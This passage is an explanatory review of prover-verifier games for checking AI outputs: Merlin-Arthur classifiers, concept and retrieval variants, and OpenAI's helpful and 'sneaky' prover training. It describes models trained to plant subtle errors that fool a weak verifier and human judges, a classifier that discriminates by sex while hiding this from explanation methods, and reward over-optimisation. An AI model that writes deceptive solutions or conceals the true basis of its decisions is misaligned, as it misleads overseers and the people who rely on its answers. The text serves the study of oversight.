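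Precision also translates into information. With two equally common classes, learning the class is worth one bit. A guaranteed precision *p* above one half means that Merlin's selections supply on average at least 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Here is what the bound guarantees when both errors are 5 percent and the classes are equal in size:

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
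|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.01 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 0.44 | None |

The same test scores can therefore mean a good guarantee or no guarantee at all, depending on two numbers that the test doesn't measure.

To show why κ matters, Wäldchen and colleagues describe a set of 14 images. The first class has six images that each show a different fish, and one image that shows six fruits. The second class has six images that each show one of those fruits, and one image that shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works on every image except the two that show six objects. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, about 86 percent. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is one half and seeing it doesn't help identify the class. Here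 κ is 6. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, completeness and soundness would both be 99 percent, but the features would be just as useless.

Such a case is unlikely with real images, but Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm that a given dataset has a small κ. They proved that κ is at most the number of possible features in an image. For rectangular cutouts of a fixed size, that is roughly the number of pixels, which is 784 for an MNIST digit. Putting 784 into the formula with the 5 percent errors gives a guaranteed precision below zero. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, shows that finding a set of features with a large κ is closely related to finding very dense clusters in a network, a problem that computers probably can't solve efficiently. This makes deliberate exploitation less likely, but it doesn't provide a value of κ to put into the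 bound.

The other unknown, α, depends on how hard Morgana's search is. In another constructed example, Merlin proves one class by showing a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a certain total. Images of the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others, so the selection is uninformative. But Morgana can exploit this only by finding the pixels that add up to the total, which is known to be a hard problem, so Arthur would score 100 percent on both measures. Wäldchen and colleagues expect α to be reasonably large in practice if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. For small tables of data, Morgana can try every selection, because there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 columns.

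### Hiding a bias from the explanation

In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system on US census records to accept only men. Merlin could send Arthur one column of each record. They added a penalty for sending the column "sex", to see whether the system could discriminate without its explanations revealing it.

| Arthur's training | Penalty for sending "sex" | What Merlin sends | Result |
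|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores soundness | None | "Sex" | Discriminates openly |
| Ignores soundness | 3.5 | "Education" for men, "hours per week" for women | Discriminates covertly |
| Rewards soundness | 3.5 | "Sex" | Discriminates openly |
| Rewards soundness | 10 | Other columns | 45% correct, close to chance |

With soundness of at least 90 percent, the system could discriminate or hide the reason, but not both. The researchers had removed the columns "marital status" and "relationship", which are strongly correlated with sex. When they put them back, the system with the heavy penalty got 71 percent right, mostly by sending "relationship". The theorem allows this because the column does indicate a person's sex, but people have to judge whether using it amounts to discrimination.

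For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to hide the role of "sex" from six popular explanation methods. Those classifiers stayed about 98 percent accurate, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the "sex" column. This is good evidence that a hostile prover adds something the usual methods lack, although a table with so few columns is easy to search. They suggest that an outside auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's hiring system. The test would be convincing only if the auditor's Morgana had as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

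They checked the bound on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small selections recur across these images, so they could estimate the true precision by counting. One selection from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. They calculated the bound by assuming that κ and α are modest constants, and it was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits. These results fit the assumption, but two pairs of digits are limited evidence for it.

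Wäldchen and colleagues also tried replacing the honest and hostile provers with a single network for each class, which argued for that class on every image, much as the 2021 prover always argues for "yes". They expected this to be more stable, but it was considerably less stable. They suggest this may be because each network has to help Arthur on some images and fool it on others.

### From pixels to concepts

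The pixel version stops working well on larger images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) had the helpers choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each image fits each word in a fixed vocabulary. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the image from them or rejects it. They tested this on CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes), ImageNet-1k (1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes) and COCOLogic (photos sorted by logical rules about their contents). ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier that sees the whole picture.

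| Dataset | ResNet-50: accuracy | Pixel version: completeness / soundness | Concept version: completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |

The pixel version's high soundness means little by itself, since an Arthur that rejects everything is also sound. The concept version is clearly better, but some of its lead over ResNet-50 probably comes from CLIP, which learned from far more images than these datasets contain. The soundness scores also measure Arthur only against the small Morgana network it trained with. A fresh search on each image might fool Arthur more often.

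Limiting Arthur to 32 features restricts his information less when the features are concepts than when they are pixels. CLIP computes every concept score from the whole image, so a score for "mug" may reflect the kitchen around it. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They use the bound to motivate their design and don't measure it in their experiments.

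They also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant detail, such as a grey cube, is associated with one class during training but not in the test. When every training image contained the shortcut, the game didn't reliably help. On the three-class version, accuracy on clean images was 94.2 percent with the game and 95.0 percent for a similar model trained without provers. When 105 clean images made up 1 percent of the training data, accuracy was 97.1 percent with the game and 94.8 percent without. This fits the theory, because a shortcut that holds throughout the training data is informative about the class there, so Morgana has no image in which she can use it to mislead Arthur.

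### From images to documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applied the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search system. Here the language model plays Arthur. Parcalabescu, one of the four researchers, explains the method with a supplier's contract in a post for the German company Aleph Alpha, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*. A buyer reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it. One clause of the contract sets a limit of ten days, and another requires written notice. Merlin keeps the ten-day clause, and Arthur should answer that the notice was late. Morgana hides that clause and leaves the other, which makes the notice look valid. Arthur should then say that the documents don't settle the matter.

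A program ranks the sentences by importance by hiding one at a time and recording how far Arthur's probability of the correct answer falls. Merlin hides the lowest-ranked sentences and Morgana hides the highest-ranked ones. The program repeats the ranking throughout training, so Morgana always removes what Arthur currently relies on. Neither prover is a trained model, and the ranking comes from Arthur's own probabilities, so no stronger model is involved.

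Morgana's test is also stricter here. Wäldchen and colleagues let Arthur pass by naming the right class or answering "don't know", but here he must answer "don't know", because a language model may remember the right answer from its earlier training rather than find it in the document.

Parcalabescu reports the developers' own results on five question-answering benchmarks. Wrong answers given without sufficient evidence fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by up to 35 points compared with instructing the model to abstain. A "grounding score", the guaranteed share of the answer's information that came from the document, rose by up to 0.38. The score is one bit minus the entropy of a combined error rate, so it drops quickly as errors increase. An error rate of 5 percent gives a score of 0.71, and 10 percent gives 0.53.

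Parcalabescu argues that choosing the sentences only approximately makes the guarantee more cautious, and that a better choice could only raise the score. This is convincing for Merlin, and for a clumsy Morgana that leaves the decisive sentence in place. It is less convincing for a cleverer Morgana that leaves sentences more likely to tempt Arthur into answering, since he would then abstain less often and the score would fall. Morgana can only hide sentences in this setup, so Arthur learns to notice missing evidence but gets no practice with arguments that contain a false step.

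## How OpenAI trained a small verifier against a helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI let the prover write complete solutions to maths problems in English. In the games described so far, a prover could only send symbols, aim a window, choose features or hide sentences. The OpenAI prover also chooses which answer to argue for, instead of always arguing for "yes". The verifier reads the problem and the solution and outputs a convincingness score, which rises with its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

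### Models, problems and labels

Both players come from the GPT-4 family of language models, but the prover is much larger than the verifier. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training, or pretraining, used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. The researchers lightly fine-tuned both models on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations, but did not give them the extensive later training that a chat product receives. When they repeated the experiment with models that had no special training in maths, the game developed in much the same way.

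The problems are from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna; the solver must find the father's age, which is 45. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems made with ChatGPT so that a shortage of problems would not limit training. Some of the synthetic answers may be wrong, but verifiers trained on synthetic problems had similar test accuracy to those trained on real ones.

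A program compares the last line of each solution with the ground-truth label. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out counts as correct. The verifier therefore learns to penalise bad reasoning only to the extent that it leads to wrong answers.

The method needs labels, which limits where it applies. Kirchner and colleagues consider it fully general as long as there is a finite set of final answers, and they would like to extend it to coding and to data on human preferences. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), however, argues that adversarial training for verifiers on tasks like GSM8K depends on a rule that can check the answer, so it doesn't carry over to models that score responses in general.

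The researchers randomly split the problems in half and trained the verifier on one half and the prover on the other, so that the verifier couldn't score the prover's solutions by remembering the answers.

### One prover, two roles

The helpful prover and the sneaky prover are the same network with different instructions. Both prompts ask for a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky prompt also has a paragraph asking the model to "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution", supposedly as a study aid. That paragraph tells the model not to point out the flaw, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same. For each problem, the training program chooses one of the two roles with equal probability.

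The sneaky prover doesn't receive the correct answer. To be wrong reliably, it has to estimate the right answer and give a different one. The two provers share one set of weights, so training in one role can affect performance in the other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the shared weights were the cause.

### The training loop

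The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Sample several solutions to each of the verifier's problems from the untrained prover, using a prompt that contains two worked examples. Grade the solutions and keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Train a verifier on these solutions, starting from its original weights.
3. Freeze the verifier. Train a prover on the other half of the problems, also starting from its original weights. For each problem, draw a role, sample a batch of solutions, have the verifier score them, and compute the rewards.
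4. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. Sample solutions to the verifier's problems from the new prover in both roles, and balance them again. Put them into the verifier's training data in place of some of the older solutions.
6. Go back to step 2.

Every round uses the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of verifier training. The original prover and the provers from all earlier rounds contribute equal shares of the data. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so a later verifier can be better than an earlier one only because it learned from different examples.

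Step 5 makes the verifier harder to fool. Early on, the sneaky prover easily finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Those solutions then become training examples labelled as wrong, and the same trick no longer works in the next round. In samples published by OpenAI, a first-round sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. A third-round sneaky prover made no arithmetic errors but multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The verifier can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but to catch the second it has to compare the solution with the problem.

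Training is supposed to end when the sneaky prover can no longer find a convincing wrong solution. Some experiments didn't use the stopping rule in step 4 and instead ran every round for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 training steps. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference.

### How the verifier learns to rank solutions

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Let *V*(*x*, *z*) be its score for solution *z* to problem *x*. This score can be any number, positive or negative. For two solutions *z*₁ and *z*₂, let *d* be 1 if only *z*₁ is correct, −1 if only *z*₂ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. The loss to minimise is

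L = E[ −ln σ( *d* · (*V*(*x*, *z*₁) − *V*(*x*, *z*₂)) ) ] + λ E[ *V*(*x*, *z*)² ],

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability. The formula that Kirchner and colleagues printed has no minus sign in front of the logarithm. Anyone who minimised that version would train the verifier to rank wrong solutions above correct ones.

Suppose the verifier scores a correct solution 3 and a wrong one 1. The first term is then −ln σ(2), about 0.13. If the scores were swapped, it would be about 2.13. A pair with two correct or two wrong solutions contributes ln 2 whatever the scores, so the verifier learns nothing from it.

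The second term keeps the scores close to zero, so scores of 1 and −1 give a lower loss than 3 and 1, although the difference is the same. Without this term, the loss would depend only on the differences between scores, and the verifier could add 100 to every score for one problem without changing it. In early trials, the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is calculated for each solution separately, gave much the same training dynamics. Kirchner and colleagues chose the pairwise loss because it was easier to engineer.

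### Three rewards for the prover

The prover trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. A small penalty also discourages it from drifting away from its original behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards:

- The signed relative reward (their "Signed Relative Convincingness") first subtracts the batch average from each score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets its relative score if it fits the role, meaning that it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. If it doesn't fit the role, it gets minus its relative score.
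- The correctness-gated reward (their "Correctness-Gated Convincingness") gives a solution its original score if it fits the role. Otherwise it gives −2, which is lower than practically any score from the verifier.
- The score-only reward is the verifier's score, and the prover has no role.

Here is one batch of four solutions. Their average score is 0.75.

| Solution | Score | Relative score | Signed relative, helpful | Correctness-gated, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, sneaky |
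|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 | −2.25 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.75 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1.75 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards rank solution A highest in the helpful role, but they disagree about B and C. Under the correctness-gated reward, the correct but unconvincing C gets 0 and the wrong B gets −2. Under the signed relative reward, C gets −1 and B gets −0.25, so the wrong solution ranks above the correct but less convincing one. The signed relative reward still doesn't encourage the helpful prover to make errors more convincing. If B had scored 5 instead of 1, the average would have been 1.75 and B would have received −3.25, the lowest reward in the batch.

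The signed relative reward worked better in training than the correctness-gated reward, even though it depends less on correctness. With the signed relative reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to find convincing wrong solutions, as it should if the verifier is improving. With the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5.

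The sneaky columns suggest a reason. Under the correctness-gated reward, D gets more than either correct solution, although it is the least convincing of the four. A sneaky prover can therefore raise its reward immediately just by being wrong. Under the signed relative reward, D gets −1, the same as C, so the prover gains nothing from a wrong answer unless the solution is also more convincing than average. Consistent with this, when the sneaky prover was trained with the correctness-gated reward, its accuracy dropped quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly.

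The comparison was not quite fair, though, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's data for the signed relative reward, then used the same mix for the correctness-gated reward. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped the correctness-gated reward.

### When the verifier learns style instead of correctness

Kirchner and colleagues think the correctness-gated reward did worse because it let the two roles develop different styles. Suppose the helpful prover writes numbered steps and is right 95 percent of the time, while the sneaky prover writes paragraphs and is wrong 95 percent of the time. A verifier that accepts numbered steps and rejects paragraphs will judge about 95 percent of their solutions correctly without checking any arithmetic, but the next sneaky prover can fool it by numbering its steps.

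A solution's style still reveals its label after the data is balanced. Half of each prover's solutions are correct, but most of the correct ones come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role.

To measure the problem, the researchers trained a very small discriminator model to tell which role had written a solution. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

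| Prover's reward | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative | Close to 1 by the end | Close to 0.5 throughout |
| Correctness-gated | High | High |

The discriminator was so small that it probably relied on surface features, and a verifier could have learned the same shortcut. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that once the helpful and sneaky provers have separated in this way, more solutions from them do little to make the verifier more robust.

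The fall to 0.5 is encouraging because it may mean that the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions in the helpful prover's style, as intended. But by the later rounds the sneaky prover also took much longer to start giving mostly wrong answers, so for much of the last round the discriminator may have been comparing correct solutions with other correct solutions. Comparing only the wrong sneaky solutions with the correct helpful ones would help to settle this. The difference in results between the two rewards is still good evidence that the choice of reward affects how far the roles separate. It is weaker evidence that separation slowed the verifier's improvement, because the rewards differ in other ways too.

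### Training on the verifier's score alone

With the score-only reward, the prover has no separate helpful and sneaky roles. Kirchner and colleagues call this version "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximise it. They train the prover to maximise the verifier's score until fewer than 20 percent of its answers are correct. They then sample solutions from every stage of that training, balance the correct and wrong ones, and add them to the next verifier's data.

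The prover generally took longer to reach this collapse in later rounds, so the verifiers became harder to exploit. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher accuracy before the collapse. But the verifiers' resistance to the other two rewards improved only in some cases. A small pilot test with human judges showed no significant gain in legibility.

This version closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat models. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the chat model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the effects of repeating this process for four rounds. They used a chat model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human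 judges. They compared several ways of passing data and weights from one round to the next, so their results are a useful check on OpenAI's choices.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the chat model from its original weights was robust, though it limited how far the model could improve. With other starting points, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This supports OpenAI's decision to restart the prover. But Wolf and colleagues also found that training the reward model on all the data from every round worked much better than the alternatives, including sampling from each round to keep the dataset at a constant size. OpenAI's mixture also has a constant size, so it may have thrown away useful examples, though keeping everything makes each round of reward-model training take longer than the last. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds whichever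 choices Wolf and colleagues made.

None of these experiments had a sneaky role or ground-truth labels, so they provide little evidence about whether the same flaws would persist in the full game.

### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues also proved that in an idealised version of their game, the stable outcomes are those in which the verifier is complete and sound. The version has the verifier commit first, as in the orders of play that worked in 2021. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to problem *x* and *s*(*x*) the sneaky prover's. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, now between 0 and 1, and let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The definitions are slightly different from before:

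- Completeness: for every problem, *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1. The helpful prover has to be right as well as convincing.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover in the same model family, a wrong solution gets a score of 0.

The researchers used only one model family because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. A verifier that is sound in this sense might still be fooled by a more capable prover.

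The two players maximise these quantities:

- Verifier: R_V = −½ E[ *l*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*))) ] − ½ E[ *l*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*))) ]
- Prover: R_P = ½ E[ *r*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*))) ] + ½ E[ *r*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*))) ]

The loss *l* is zero when the score equals the label and positive otherwise. The second input to the reward *r* is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the score.

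The theorem states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. It assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution, and that the prover can choose any solution to any problem.

One direction of the proof works like the 2021 proof. If the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound, neither can do better. The only addition is the sneaky prover, which gets *r*(0, 1) for any wrong solution and would get less for a correct one.

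For the other direction, start with an equilibrium. As in the 2021 proof, the verifier's loss there must be zero, because it could have committed to a perfect rule, here one that gives every correct solution 1 and every wrong solution 0. (The 2024 proof takes this step for granted, while Kim and Lee spell it out in their version.) Each way of failing to be complete or sound now leads to a contradiction:

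1. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution.
2. If its solution is correct but scores less than 1, the verifier's loss is above zero.
3. If some wrong solution *z* scores above 0, the sneaky prover can't be using it already, because the verifier's loss would then be above zero. The sneaky prover must be sending either a wrong solution that scores 0 or a correct one. In both cases it would earn more by switching to *z*.

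The perfect rule makes the theorem less informative than it looks. A verifier with that rule could work out the age of Shawna's father by itself, compare it with the last line of the solution and skip the reasoning. The helpful prover would then get the highest score for writing only "Answer: 45". The theorem doesn't require the verifier to be weak, so it can't explain why training should make solutions easier to check. If training does so, it is because a small verifier can't solve the problems reliably and has to use the solution's reasoning.

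The training departs from the theorem in other ways. A language model gives random outputs and can't represent every possible way of answering. The theorem also needs a loss of exactly zero, which trained networks generally don't reach. The signed relative reward breaks the condition that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, as solutions B and C showed. The correctness-gated reward satisfies that condition, apart from the range of the scores, but it trained worse.

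Like the 2021 experiments, OpenAI's training only approximates the game's order of play. The verifier learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote instead of anticipating how the next prover will respond, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the result as an approximate, local equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day add that OpenAI trained only with the one-message protocol from 2021. They had shown that this protocol's link between equilibria and valid proofs is fragile.

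### How much weaker the verifier can be

Since the verifier's weakness matters so much, Kirchner and colleagues varied its size while keeping the prover the same. With the signed relative reward, they found the following:

| Verifier's pretraining compute, as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Much the same healthy dynamics throughout |
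| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness over the rounds |

A prover trained with the smallest verifier answered the question about Shawna's father with a long string of phrases about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then calculated sums of money and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that checking may be fundamentally impossible for a verifier this limited. If the verifier's scores hardly depend on the mathematics, training gives the prover little incentive to get the mathematics right.

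The paper gives a different explanation for the failure when the prover and verifier are the same size, which is that a sneaky prover that closely resembles the verifier can more easily simulate its mistakes and so keeps finding new ones to exploit. This explains why the verifier didn't become more robust, but less clearly why the solutions were also hard to read. A simple explanation is that a verifier as capable as the prover can follow a convoluted solution, or solve the problem itself, so the prover gains little by writing clearly.

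The score-only reward gave a similar pattern. Verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most from repeated rounds, while those at or below 1/1,000 and those equal to the prover benefited less. The pattern is more believable because it appeared with two different rewards. But the researchers had tuned the data mixture only for a verifier at 1/1,000, and they can't rule out that the extreme sizes benefited less only because they needed other settings.

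If the lower limit is real, a prover can't be arbitrarily more capable than its verifier and still learn from the verifier's judgments. This matters because the method is mainly meant to help people check models more capable than they are. The limit probably also depends on the task. These experiments used only grade-school math problems, and a verifier that can check those may be far too weak to check a proof in research mathematics.

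### Rebuilding the method with open models

OpenAI has not disclosed the exact sizes of its models. The researchers also used the default settings from ChatGPT's training for matters such as the learning rate, which anyone repeating the experiment has to work out again. Kim and Lee rebuilt the method with open models and reported what they changed:

| | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
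| Prover | GPT-4 family | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Verifier | GPT-4 family, far smaller | Qwen2-1.5B |
| Verifier's loss | Pairwise | Cross-entropy |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | RLOO |
| Scores in the prover's reward | Batch average subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
| Correct answer shown to the sneaky prover | No | Yes |

RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO, scores each solution by its reward minus the average reward of the others in its batch. Kim and Lee made the last two changes in the table because training was too slow without them. They used 16,000 problems, half for each player. For their own variant of the game, they list settings that could serve as a starting point: four solutions per prompt, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the prover and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the verifier, and λ = 0.005.

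Kim and Lee reproduced some of OpenAI's observations. The helpful prover's accuracy started to fall partway through a round, and the sneaky prover eventually could no longer produce convincing errors. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, so Kim and Lee stopped there. But the resulting helpful prover solved only 22.3 percent of the test problems, compared with 57.0 percent for the same model trained purely for correctness.

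The rebuilt version is not a close test of OpenAI's result, because its prover has fewer than five times as many parameters as its verifier and its sneaky prover was given the answer as extra help. If the sneaky prover stops succeeding by the end of training, the verifier may have become robust, or a 7-billion-parameter model with this training may not be very good at writing convincing wrong solutions. The training curves would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires new attacks on the finished verifier.

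## What the OpenAI training produced, and how people judged it

Kirchner and colleagues ran new attacks on their finished verifiers and paid people to judge the provers' solutions. The experiments date from 2024, and current models solve nearly all grade-school problems of this kind, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because they test whether solutions written to score well with a small model are also easier for people to check.

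### Training for correctness alone

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover without a verifier, using a program that rewarded it for the right final answer. They used the same learning algorithm as in the game, and the same penalty for drifting from the original behaviour.

This prover became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it started to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. Accuracy dropped sharply at about 8,000 training steps because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

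The reward depends only on the last line, so training keeps whatever text helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it makes sense. Solving a problem three times may well help a model get it right, but a reader then has three solutions to check.

People had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the original prover and from the baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They could reliably tell the original prover's correct solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained baseline, and OpenAI reported "nearly twice as many errors". Accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where users most need to be able to check its answers.

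The baseline may look worse than necessary. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They also report no run that rewarded correctness while penalising length, so we can't tell how much of the game's advantage a simple length penalty would have given.

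### How hard the verifiers were to fool

The sneaky prover had more difficulty fooling the verifiers as the rounds went on. This could be because the verifiers improved, but the sneaky prover also shares its weights with the helpful prover, so training in the helpful role may have hindered it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, with no helpful role, against the verifiers from five rounds.

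| Attacker's reward | Purpose of the attack | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative | Remove the effect of shared weights | 95% of answers are wrong, and the wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Correctness-gated | Test robustness to a different reward | The same |
| Score-only | Test robustness to plain maximisation of the score | Fewer than 20% of answers are correct |

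The attacks generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps on any verifier after round 0. When it had 1/1,000, the signed relative and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4. The solutions that people later judged came from training with the smaller verifier.

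These results resolve the worry about shared weights. They also show that fooling a later verifier takes more computation, at least with this method. But Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and recommend adding standard adversarial attack methods, including ones that use the verifier's weights.

A second test measured how well the verifier chooses between solutions. The researchers took *n* of the helpful prover's solutions to a problem, half of them correct and half wrong, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Without this balance, a verifier that scored at random would still do well if the prover was right 90 percent of the time.

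The test gets harder as *n* grows, because the verifier only has to score one wrong solution above the correct ones to fail. Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem and found that results improved over the rounds. But they paired each verifier with the helpful prover from the same round, so the improvement could come from a better verifier or from solutions that were easier to judge. The wrong solutions were also the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test shows progress on ordinary errors but gives little evidence about planted ones.

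### What the planted errors looked like

One of the published round 0 solutions answers a problem about John, who takes three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, which leaves 180 − 135 = 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky prover correctly calculated that the second exam takes 90 minutes. It then added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. All three of these calculations are wrong, but the verifier gave the solution a high score.

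One sneaky solution from round 3 answers a problem in which Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and each should pay $75. The sneaky prover added up the areas correctly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Without making any further errors, it rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each pays $100.

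Some late errors were less subtle. Another high-scoring solution from round 3 counts 14 days between 1 November and 28 February by calculating 28 − 11 as 14, then divides 70 by 75 to get about 16.7.

To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of short portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low, which fits a pattern of one bad step in otherwise sound text. The low ratings also mean that GPT-4 could still find the bad step, so errors that were subtle for the small verifier were not subtle for a larger model.

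It is much less certain whether the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot. The evidence comes from an early pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Everyone judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. They label the pilot's charts "potentially flawed".

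If the judges got better with practice, the measured decline understates how much harder the later solutions were to judge. But if they got tired, fatigue alone could explain the decline. The pilot can't separate the two effects, yet the paper's abstract reports the decline without mentioning this.

The human results for the score-only reward and for a verifier as large as the prover come from the same pilot, so they deserve the same caution.

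If the finding about sneaky solutions holds up, it supports using a small model as a stand-in for a human reader, because wrong solutions that the small model accepts also tend to convince people. It would also mean that the training produces a model that is good at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to write flawed solutions for training critics, which are models that point out errors.

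### The helpful prover and the legibility tax

The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, and its solutions stayed coherent. Kim and Lee read its final accuracy from Kirchner and colleagues' chart as about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the baseline trained for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half of the baseline's improvement. These figures imply that the original prover solved around 40 percent of the problems.

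| Prover | Approximate accuracy | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% (implied) | Reliably |
| Helpful prover, last round | 60% | About as well as the original's |
| Trained for correctness alone | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |

The legibility tax here is the 20-percentage-point difference between the last two rows. The game let the model improve without the loss of legibility seen in the baseline, but it did not make people better at judging solutions than they were at the start.

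The problem about Shawna's father shows how the writing changed. The original prover gave Shawna's age as "3² = 9" with no explanation. That is correct, but only because Aliya is 3, and the reader can't tell whether the model tripled her age or squared it. By round 5, the helpful prover wrote that Aliya is 3 and that Shawna is three times as old before multiplying 3 by 3.

The twenty-point figure comes from one setup and won't necessarily hold in others. In Kim and Lee's smaller version, where the untrained model solved 9.6 percent of the test problems, the game produced only about a quarter of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone, compared with half in OpenAI's version.

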